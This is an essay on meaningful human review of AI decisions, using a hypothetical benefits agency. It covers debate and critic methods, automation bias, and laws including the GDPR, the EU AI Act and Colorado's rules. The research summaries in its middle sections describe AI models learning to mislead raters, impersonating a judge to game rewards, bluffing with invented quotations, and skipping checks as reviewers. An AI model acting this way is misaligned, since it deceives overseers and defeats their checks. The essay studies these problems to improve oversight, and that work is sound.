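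Some human reviews make decisions worse. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* describes an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in which 292 students predicted other people's scores in a maths test, with recommendations from a statistical model or from other people. Students who could adjust the recommendations made them less accurate on average. They were also less likely to adjust a recommendation when its error was large than when it was small, although a reviewer should be most useful when errors are large. The students weren't experts and had only short profiles to work from, but many real reviewers have little more information.

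In breast screening, the ScreenTrustCAD study compared AI with the usual pair of radiologists. AI alone found 98% as many cancers, which met the study's standard for being no worse, and one radiologist with AI found 104% as many. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, adding people's refusals to the classifier's barely raised the share of dangerous commands caught. Automatic blocking also worked well in a separate part of Hossain and colleagues' study. It reduced the number of attacks in which an AI agent completed an unsafe action from 52 to six out of 120 for one agent, and from 58 to seven for another. Each agent also completed four fewer of 120 legitimate tasks. When the monitoring software had incomplete records, though, blocking everything uncertain reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those uncertain cases to a person.

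Removing a useless step is also more honest than keeping it. Wharton warns that requiring human review without rewarding it can create an illusion of control. Claimants who believe an official has read their file may be less likely to question a mistake. Bastani and Cachon's research suggests that an organisation may rationally choose to rely on the AI and accept occasional failures.

The case against removing human review is that people sometimes know things the AI can't. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that a user's instructions are often too vague for any software to work out what the user would allow, because only the user has the missing information. They add that an attacker who can mislead an AI agent may also be able to mislead the AI that guards it. They also cite existing practice. Of the 21 agent systems they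 examined in April 2026, 15 asked people to approve actions and none relied on AI alone to judge what the user intended. That last argument is weaker now that Anthropic has made its classifier the default for many users. The first applies mainly where the reviewer also gave the instructions. A benefits official, for example, has no private knowledge of what a claimant's bank statement should contain.

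Human review can also be valuable at a few important points even if it is useless at hundreds of small ones. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had AI agents carry out social science projects from start to finish. When the agents worked without human approval and wrote their own analysis code, 72% of the projects had a critical failure. The rate was 16% when people had to approve the research question, the method and the decision to publish, and fixed code handled the data and calculations. This comparison changed both human approval and the code at once, but a further 80 runs suggest that each change helped. In the paper's mathematical model, full automation of a step is better when the reviewer's time would do more good in general supervision of the project.

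An organisation that removes a review also loses its main source of information about the AI's mistakes, so it should keep checking a random sample in full. It can remove the step for some decisions and keep it for others. The agency could give check (a) to software, which would free 100 minutes a day, enough to make check (d) on 20 more files. The agency has a much weaker case for removing the person who reads the bank statement before a household loses its income, because that person can find the error if given five minutes to look.

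## Using AI critics and debate to support a hurried reviewer

A reviewer who can't make every check can hand some of the work to other AI systems. Scalable oversight methods let people supervise AI work they could not fully check unaided, usually with help from other AI systems. Researchers in this field mostly have in mind judges who lack the knowledge to check an answer, whereas the benefits reviewer lacks time and has only four minutes for a file they could check in 12. The methods may still help, because most of them reduce the person's work.

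### What each method leaves for the person

| Method | Steps | What the person still checks |
|---|---|---|
| AI critique | A second AI reads the recommendation and the file, then lists the faults it finds | Whether each listed fault is real |
| Debate | Two AIs argue for opposite answers and reply to each other | Which side is right on the disputed point |
| Decomposition | An AI splits the decision into smaller questions, which people or other AIs answer | One small question, or a sample of the answers, and whether they add up |
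| Legibility training | Developers train the AI to write answers that a weaker checker can verify | The whole answer, in a form that is quicker to check |

Suppose the agency's AI recommends stopping a payment because it misread a balance of £2,000 as £20,000. A critic would report the misread balance, perhaps among other objections, and the reviewer would open the statement to check the criticism. In a debate, one AI would defend the recommendation, another would attack it, and the reviewer would decide what the statement shows. Decomposition would make the balance a separate question. An AI trained for legibility would give the balance with the page and line it came from.

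The agency's five checks are already a simple decomposition, and they show its main weakness, which is that splitting a decision into questions doesn't guarantee that anyone answers all of them.

### A small check that an opponent chooses

Debate also leaves the reviewer with one small check, but an opponent looking for faults chooses it. In a collapsed review, the reviewer compares addresses because it is quick, but a matching address is no evidence about the bank statement. An opponent that wins by defeating the recommendation would point to the balance instead. If an able opponent found only a trivial objection, that would be some evidence that the other checks would have revealed nothing either. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, hoped that false claims would be harder to defend than to refute.

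For this to work, the opponent has to find the fault, the disputed point has to settle the whole decision, and the reviewer has to judge that point correctly. If the reviewer makes no other check, the catch rate is

*o* × *s* × *j*

where *o* is the share of wrong recommendations in which the opponent finds the fault, *s* is the share of those in which the disputed point settles the decision, and *j* is the share of those that the reviewer judges correctly. With values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the agency would catch about 19 of its 30 daily errors, compared with nine if reviewers make checks (a) to (c). With 0.6 for all three, it would catch six or seven and would do better without the debate.

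The opponent may miss the fault because it has the same weakness as the AI it is attacking. Two copies of one model could misread the same blurred digit. The opponent is also likely to overlook omissions, since every AI reviewer in Litvak's test of psychology papers missed the same seven.

Checking one small point may also fail to settle the whole case. A bank balance can show whether a claimant has too much money, but whether two people live as a couple may depend on a dozen weak signs, and an opponent could be right about one of them without changing the answer. Some arguments are too complex for the opponent to isolate a small point. Suppose the AI claims that 300 transactions add up to undeclared income. The opponent may have good reason to think the total is wrong but be unable to find the faulty entries, so it has nothing specific to show the reviewer. Researchers call these obfuscated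 arguments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a form of debate in 2025 that is meant to reduce the problem, but their work is theoretical.

Finally, the reviewer may side with whichever AI writes better. An opponent rewarded for winning will also attack sound recommendations, so the reviewer may reject right recommendations as well as approve wrong ones. If reviewers wrongly upheld 10% of the objections to the agency's 570 sound files, they would send back 57 right recommendations a day. At 15 minutes each, writing those rejections would take more than a third of their time. A critic free to agree with the recommendation should cause fewer of these disputes.

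### What hurried raters teach an AI

Developers often train AI models on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the raters check only one thing, the model learns to get that thing right. An agency that trained its AI on approvals from reviewers who did only check (a) would reward the AI for correct addresses but not for reading bank statements properly.

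Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave experienced Python programmers ten minutes to decide whether an AI-written program was correct. In a pilot, the programmers mostly relied on simple tests they wrote themselves, an average of 2.4 per program. The researchers then trained a model with an automatic reward based on this habit, given to any program that passed the two simplest tests available. The reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

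After training, people approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's programs, though the programs were barely more likely to be correct. People accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6%. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a person wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all three to five tests a person wrote. The programs were also harder to read, so people depended more on their tests. The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't being lazier.

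Wen and colleagues built the narrow check into the reward, so the programming result shows what such a reward does but not how often developers use one. Their reading task is closer to ordinary practice because one reward came from the public's preferences between chatbot answers. With that reward, the share of wrong answers that people accepted within three minutes rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The models were small by current standards. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model misled people far less often.

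Raters can teach models to write longer and more confident answers in the same way. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or long, and one in which a model trained on upvotes from a question-and-answer site wrote longer but worse answers.

### Training an AI to write checkable answers

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its work harder for a hurried reviewer to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model at OpenAI to get grade-school maths problems right. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem several ways in one answer, and its solutions became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

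The researchers then trained the model against a much smaller AI checker. The model earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the checker when it played a "helpful" role, and for wrong solutions that convinced the checker when it played a "sneaky" role. After each round, they trained a new checker on solutions from all earlier rounds. They wanted to achieve completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful model's solutions are correct and the checker accepts them. Soundness means the checker rejects every wrong solution that a sneaky model of the same kind can produce.

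Over the rounds, people given 45 seconds became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. The final model's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and much more often correct. They were correct less often than those of the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In a pilot test that the researchers say had design flaws, the sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch.

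The agency could try this only on files whose right answers it knew, because the training needs those answers. It would also have to choose the checker's size carefully, since training worked poorly when the checker was extremely small or as large as the model. The reviewer would still have to read the legible answers to benefit from them.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate reduces reward hacking when no right answers are available for training. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task well. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model on competition-style maths problems, with a weaker AI judge deciding which solutions to reward. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of solutions. The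 judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge was not changed during training, so the solutions it read must have caused it to check less.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which gained whatever reward the solver lost. The judge still worked through the solutions step by step. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, whereas without a critic it fell as training continued. This is more useful than the higher peak, because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

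But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, it won almost every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. Even then, it sometimes quibbled over the wording of a problem, which didn't settle whether the solution was correct. Telling it to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because the reward favoured attacking them. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will exploit its judge unless developers restrict it, but they acknowledge that a short word limit may prevent it from explaining a subtle error.

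### When a critic replaces the judge's own check

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps. A strong AI answered programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with each answer, and a weaker AI judged whether the answer was right. For comparison, the judge also worked without a critic, reading only the first AI's defence of its own answer.

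The table shows how often judges did their own checking in a sample of correct verdicts. The last column uses a score that weights performance on right and wrong answers equally.

| Judge | Checked, without a critic | Checked, with a critic | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | +15.7 points |
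| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | No clear change |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | No clear change |

A simpler prompt reduced the gain for Qwen3.5-35B to 7.3 points. In the bottom two rows, judges often summarised the critic's objection instead of testing it, and their review had shrunk to noting whether the critic disagreed. The critics in those rows were also no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, so we can't tell from the study which problem mattered more. The pattern is a good hypothesis, but five pairs of models are too few to establish it as a rule. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking beforehand whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge will verify what it reads.

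Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument changed almost nothing. This helps a hurried reviewer, who could read a 100-word critique in about 25 seconds. But a judge who can't check the critic's claims may still need to hear the solver's reply. When Kenton and colleagues kept their judge from reasoning at length and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic won by bluffing, for example by inventing quotations. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable.

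Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI-written critiques also helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. They also cite a 2025 comparison by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate, but success rates in all four games fell as the supervised AI became stronger than its overseer.

### How well people judge debates

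In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people with limited time answer hard reading questions. Later studies found that debate helped human judges when the debaters could quote from a text the judges couldn't see, so those studies partly tested how well debaters fetch evidence. The agency's reviewer could open the whole file but doesn't have time to read it, so a debater that quotes the right line might help in the same way.

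In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical subjects. In the main experiment, people chose which of two statements was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

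The improvement after debate is encouraging but smaller than it looks. The debate group's initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers made sure that about half the group began with a false belief about the subject. Even random answers after the debate would have raised that accuracy. With about 100 people per experiment, the nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance. Reading a debate of the maximum 600 words would also take about two and a half of the agency reviewer's four minutes.

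Combining several people's verdicts raised accuracy. When Carro and colleagues counted votes within small groups, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Discussion among people after a debate did not improve accuracy further. Voting would multiply the agency's reviewing time, so it makes sense only for a few disputed files. Reviewers' confidence might help the agency choose them, since people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall.

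Style can also influence human judges, even when an opponent can respond. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. The researchers rewrote only one side's speeches, making them longer, adding jargon, inserting logical fallacies or leaning on information introduced early. These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right.

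The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical change of style may have less effect. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, which a careful judge might fairly count in their favor. The study was too small to show an effect for any one style. Still, only 30% of people correctly identified the side with the rewritten speeches, so most wouldn't have known what to discount.

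People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier, because the study used four stories and never switched the speaking order within a story. The reasons people gave for their verdicts are a more useful clue for designers. Those who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. They may have been better judges anyway, but an agency could easily test a rule that every objection must cite a line in a document and that the reviewer must open the document before deciding.

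### Whether AI reviewers avoid the problem

An AI reviewer can skip checks even though it doesn't get tired. In Lijo's October 2026 experiment on draft briefs, he told the AI reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong when 30% were, and it looked up none of the nine figures in 29 of 40 reviews. When he told it the true rate, it looked up at least one in every review.

The reviewer was following its instructions, which counted a full check as 27 minutes and a missed error as 600. At an error rate of 3%, skipping the check would lose an average of 18 minutes, less than the check would take. At the true rate, it would lose 180. The reviewer corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, so it missed errors only in drafts where it never looked up such a line.

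In another 40 reviews, Lijo warned the reviewer to treat claims about the drafts' track record as unverified, but this didn't help. In 26 of them, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. He cites research on AI code review in which removing misleading information restored the reviewer's performance, while warning about it did not. The benefits agency could easily make the mistake of giving an AI reviewer an error rate, because its own thin review suggests one of 0.17%. With that number and similar instructions, the reviewer would probably approve everything unread.

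Teams of AI agents can also check less than a single agent does. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. Either one agent worked alone or a manager agent divided the job among eight others.

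With the model Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than five for the remaining two. Teams tested the finished software less often, and when they noticed harm, they were less likely to fix it. After the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, the average gap between a single agent and a team fell from 24 points to four.

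This suggests each agent attended to its own part and left the whole to others. However, an AI labelled the behaviour from transcripts, and the adjustment can't prove causation. In a second task, building a news recommender, the gaps were smaller and the explanation fitted less well. The study also measured how agents balanced two goals, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean they overlooked a mistake.

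Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the finished system and could change any part of it. An organisation that breaks a review into parts may need something similar. At the agency, four AIs could correctly answer checks (a) to (d) without anyone looking for the letter about the funeral.

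Adding more AI judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one copy of a small model was right 46.3% of the time, and a majority vote of five copies was right 48.2%.

### Testing the support under load

A critic or debate that works in an unhurried experiment may fail when a reviewer has 600 files waiting. An organisation can test this by planting flaws, giving reviewers less time, and comparing their judgments of answers that differ only in an easily checked feature such as length.

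Researchers have tried planted errors, limits on effort and matched answers on AI judges. Lijo combined the first two, and his reviewer caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Kenton and colleagues' 50-word limit also restricted the judge. *When the Judge Changes* used matched answers. Reversing the order of two answers changed 32% of the smallest judge's verdicts and 12% to 15% of those from the strongest models. Padding an answer with harmless text also swayed the stronger judges, though much less than the weaker ones.

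There is less evidence on people. Liu and colleagues' rewritten debates were close to a matched test. Kirchner and colleagues showed people deliberately wrong solutions under a 45-second limit, but in the flawed pilot and without a critic to help. Neither Kirchner and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues varied the time limit to see how quickly accuracy fell. Liu and colleagues made their judges spend a minimum time on each speech and excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute, so we can learn little from their results, like those of Carro and colleagues, about a reviewer hurrying through a queue.

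The agency could run the missing test on its own reviewers by planting type (d) and (e) errors, giving reviewers four minutes, two minutes or one minute per file, and providing a critic for half the files at each speed. If the critic is useful under pressure, reviewers with one minute per file should still catch more errors with it than without it. The agency should also plant false objections to sound files, such as a critic's claim that a correct balance is wrong. Reviewers who open the statement will reject those objections. If reviewers uphold most of them, they are following the critic without checking the file, and the agency has only replaced one easy check with another.

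## Judging compliance: what the law asks of a human reviewer

Laws on automated decisions test whether a person was meaningfully involved, but they rarely specify how many checks a reviewer must make. A review that has shrunk to comparing names and addresses would fail most of these tests if anyone could prove what the reviewers did. If a review fails, the decision itself may be unlawful under EU law, while in Britain and Colorado the person affected mainly gains extra rights.

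### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. It must then protect the person's rights, usually by offering human intervention and a chance to contest the decision.

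Adding a nominal reviewer doesn't get around Article 22. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A benefits reviewer who makes only check (a) may have the authority and competence but never looks at the bank statement, so the review fails this test. Reviewers who make checks (a) to (c) would probably fail too, because they don't read the statement either.

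The Court of Justice of the EU extended the article's reach in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a person's score, and a lender then refused that person a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The article can therefore still apply when a person makes the final decision, if the score in effect determines the outcome.

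The court didn't say how strong is too strong, and we can't tell from the rate of agreement, because a perfect reviewer and one who makes only check (a) both approve nearly everything. The important difference is whether anything in the file besides the name and address could have changed the decision. The ruling also fits an agency that buys scores from a contractor better than one that runs its own AI, because the court was concerned that a person dealing with two companies might get an explanation from neither.

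### Britain's 2025 reform

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in Britain's version of the GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can define the term further by regulation. The Act allows most significant automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which many benefit files contain.

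A one-check review would probably not count as meaningful human involvement, although the Act sets no minimum. The decisions would then count as automated, which is lawful for most files. The agency would break the law if it treated them as human decisions and so denied claimants the safeguards. If it knows that its review is minimal, it may find it easier to comply by admitting that the decisions are automated.

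### The EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, a system that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits is high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it. Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

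These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for systems like the agency's. Anyone relying on the Act should confirm which date is in force.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable reviewers "to remain aware" of automation bias. This is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name one. They point out that the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness, even though the bias arises in the deployer's workplace, partly because of conditions the provider doesn't control.

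They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that bias distorted a decision requires knowing the right decision. At the agency, the right decision is easy to establish when a balance was misread, but much harder when the question is whether two claimants live together as a couple.

A one-check review could fully satisfy the awareness duty. The provider could put a warning on the screen and the agency could run a training day, and reviewers would still have only four minutes for a 12-minute check. Warnings reduced automation bias in Skitka's flight simulations but didn't eliminate it. A regulator would have a better case arguing that "support" in Article 26 includes enough time. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards implementing the Act should refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

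The Commission's own research casts doubt on how much a competent reviewer can achieve. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one programmed to be fair. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions, but their prejudices still influenced them. In interviews and workshops, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that professionals needed clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

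This is evidence against relying on individual reviewers to prevent discrimination, but it doesn't show that they skipped checks. Someone who sees one application at a time may be unable to tell that an AI favours men, because the pattern appears only across many decisions. An organisation has to look for it in the combined results.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, makes the organisation prove that its review was real. It covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions about people, including those about public benefits, which means the AI's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The law applies to any "person doing business in Colorado" that uses such technology. It isn't clear from this wording whether a government agency counts, though a private contractor handling the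 agency's claims would fit more easily.

The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on November 19, 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. If an AI produces a score or recommendation about someone and the organisation reviews it before or while deciding, the rules presume that it influenced the decision. To rebut this, the organisation can offer evidence that the decision-maker:

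- independently reviewed "substantial information" other than the AI's output;
- had "the time reasonably necessary" to do so;
- had the authority to conduct their own review; and
- had enough expertise in the subject.

A decision that went against the AI's output also counts as evidence. In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager reads work samples and interviews every candidate, but also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review, while a manager who simply hires the top name on the AI's list can't.

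Agency reviewers who make only check (a) would meet the last two conditions but fail the first, since a matching address is hardly substantial information about a claimant's savings. The agency would also have trouble with the second condition, because by its own staffing figures reviewers have a third of the time they need. Neither version of the test in the Colorado Department of Law's August *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) included time. Its inclusion in the adopted rules matters because an outsider can check staffing and caseloads without knowing what a reviewer was thinking.

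One of the August versions listed even more convincing evidence that the decision-maker had recorded a judgment before seeing the AI's output. The department chose the other version, according to Crenshaw's (2026) *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce. An organisation could still keep such a record as proof of an independent review.

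Crenshaw objected to the October draft, which applied the presumption when the decision matched the AI's output. He argued that this would catch a trained reviewer who reached the same answer independently, so the rule "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". He is right that agreement proves little. But a presumption only decides who has to produce the evidence, and the organisation is much better placed to do that than a claimant who has never seen the file. Even a careful organisation would have to document the care it took.

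### What follows if the agency can't rebut it

Failing to rebut the presumption doesn't make a decision illegal, but it does mean that the law covers the AI. The organisation must tell people that it uses AI and, within 30 days of a decision against them, explain the part the AI played. They can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the organisation must provide if commercially reasonable. The law therefore allows a thin first review, but the person affected may be able to get a proper second one.

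The standard for that second review is higher. Under the statute, the reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider available, relevant primary evidence, understand the system's limits and main factors, and not "default to the system output". A reviewer who checked only the address would not meet this standard. Crenshaw describes the statute as requiring only a trained person with authority to override, but this omits the requirement to consider primary evidence and the ban on defaulting, which a one-check review is most likely to violate.

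Under the adopted rules, AI also "may not assist" in the second review, according to Staney. The agency could use an AI critic when it first decides a case, but not when a claimant asks for a person to look again.

Even detailed rules can leave room for a narrow check. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gave the example of a shop that refuses someone a credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the applicant's credit score was below the cut-off, and needs to do nothing more. This is reasonable if the score is right, but nobody has checked that. The draft also treated a full reversal as a sign that a review was meaningful, but even a reviewer who checks only addresses will reverse a decision now and then.

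As of December 3, 2026, the rules were adopted but not yet final, Staney reports. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and organisations have 60 days to correct a violation. A court has also suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

California's rules take effect on the same day as Colorado's law, but they apply only if a business uses AI to make a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules*). To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A reviewer who makes only one check fails the second condition, so the rules would still apply. However, California's list of significant decisions doesn't include public benefits.

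### Records of review and records of clicks

Most of these tests depend on what the reviewer considered, but an approval log normally records only who clicked and when. The table groups the records the agency might keep by what they could prove.

| Record | What it can prove |
|---|---|
| Name and time of each approval | Someone clicked |
| Five ticked boxes per file | Someone ticked them |
| Training certificates and a policy allowing overrides | Reviewers had training and formal authority |
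| Daily caseload and reviewer hours | Whether the full check was possible |
| Log of opened documents | Which checks a reviewer can't have made |
| Balance typed in from the statement before the AI's figure appears | Someone made most of check (d) |
| Rejections with specific reasons | Reviewers use their authority, and for which faults |
| Catch rate for each check, from planted errors | Whether reviewers find the faults |

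The first three are the easiest to produce, and a review that has shrunk to check (a) would still have all of them. Formal authority is particularly weak evidence. The EDPS warns that reviewers may not dare to override a system in case it turns out to be right. It recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on AI recommendations treat the system as if it were deciding alone, which is close to Colorado's presumption.

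Written reasons help only if they refer to the evidence. Colorado's August draft required reasons specific to the evidence provided, not a restatement of the AI's general logic. A reason such as "Balance on page 4 is £20,000, above the limit" shows that someone read the statement, or at least lets an auditor check whether they did. A reviewer could have copied "Claimant exceeds savings limit" from the recommendation.

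Most of these tests apply to one decision at a time, which affects how the agency should divide its reviewers' time. If reviewers spend four minutes on each of the 600 files, the agency may be unable to defend any of the decisions as properly reviewed. If they make all five checks on 200 files, it can defend those 200 and declare the other 400 automated, with whatever safeguards the law then requires. It could prioritize files in which the AI recommends stopping a payment, because most of the legal protections are for people who lose something. Wrongly continued payments would then be checked less closely, so the agency would also need to review a sample of the files in which the AI recommends continuing payment.

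### The case against requiring a reviewer

Besides objecting that these duties are vague, Green argues that people generally can't do the oversight that policies expect of them, so requiring it legitimises faulty algorithms without fixing them. A government can answer criticism of a bad system by pointing to the official who approves each decision. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review before deployment.

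In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the operator absorbs blame and so protects the system. If a household at the agency lost its home because of a misread bank statement, an inquiry would find a reviewer's name on the approval and a record showing that it took 40 seconds. The inquiry might discipline the reviewer and overlook the manager who assigned 600 files to eight people.

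Better records could make this worse. Colorado's August draft required organisations to keep a record of the reviewer's identity and the time of the review, but not of how many other files were waiting. An agency that wants to treat its staff fairly should record the caseload with each decision.

Defenders of human oversight can accept most of this and still want to keep the duty. Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), agrees that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and concludes that institutions should be designed on that assumption, with checks on the overseers. The AI Act and Colorado's law also place their duties on organisations, not individual reviewers, so a regulator that finds an unmanageable workload has a reason to blame the employer. A claimant whose bank statement the AI misread still needs someone with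 the power to correct the decision. Abolishing the duty would leave the claimant worse off unless something better replaced it.

The disagreement depends largely on whether regulators accept records that are easy to produce, such as training certificates and approval logs. If they do, Green is right that the duty mainly protects the system. Colorado's questions about time and other information are harder to answer with paperwork, but answering them still wouldn't meet his standard. An organisation could show that its reviewers had 12 minutes and opened every document without showing that they caught any errors.
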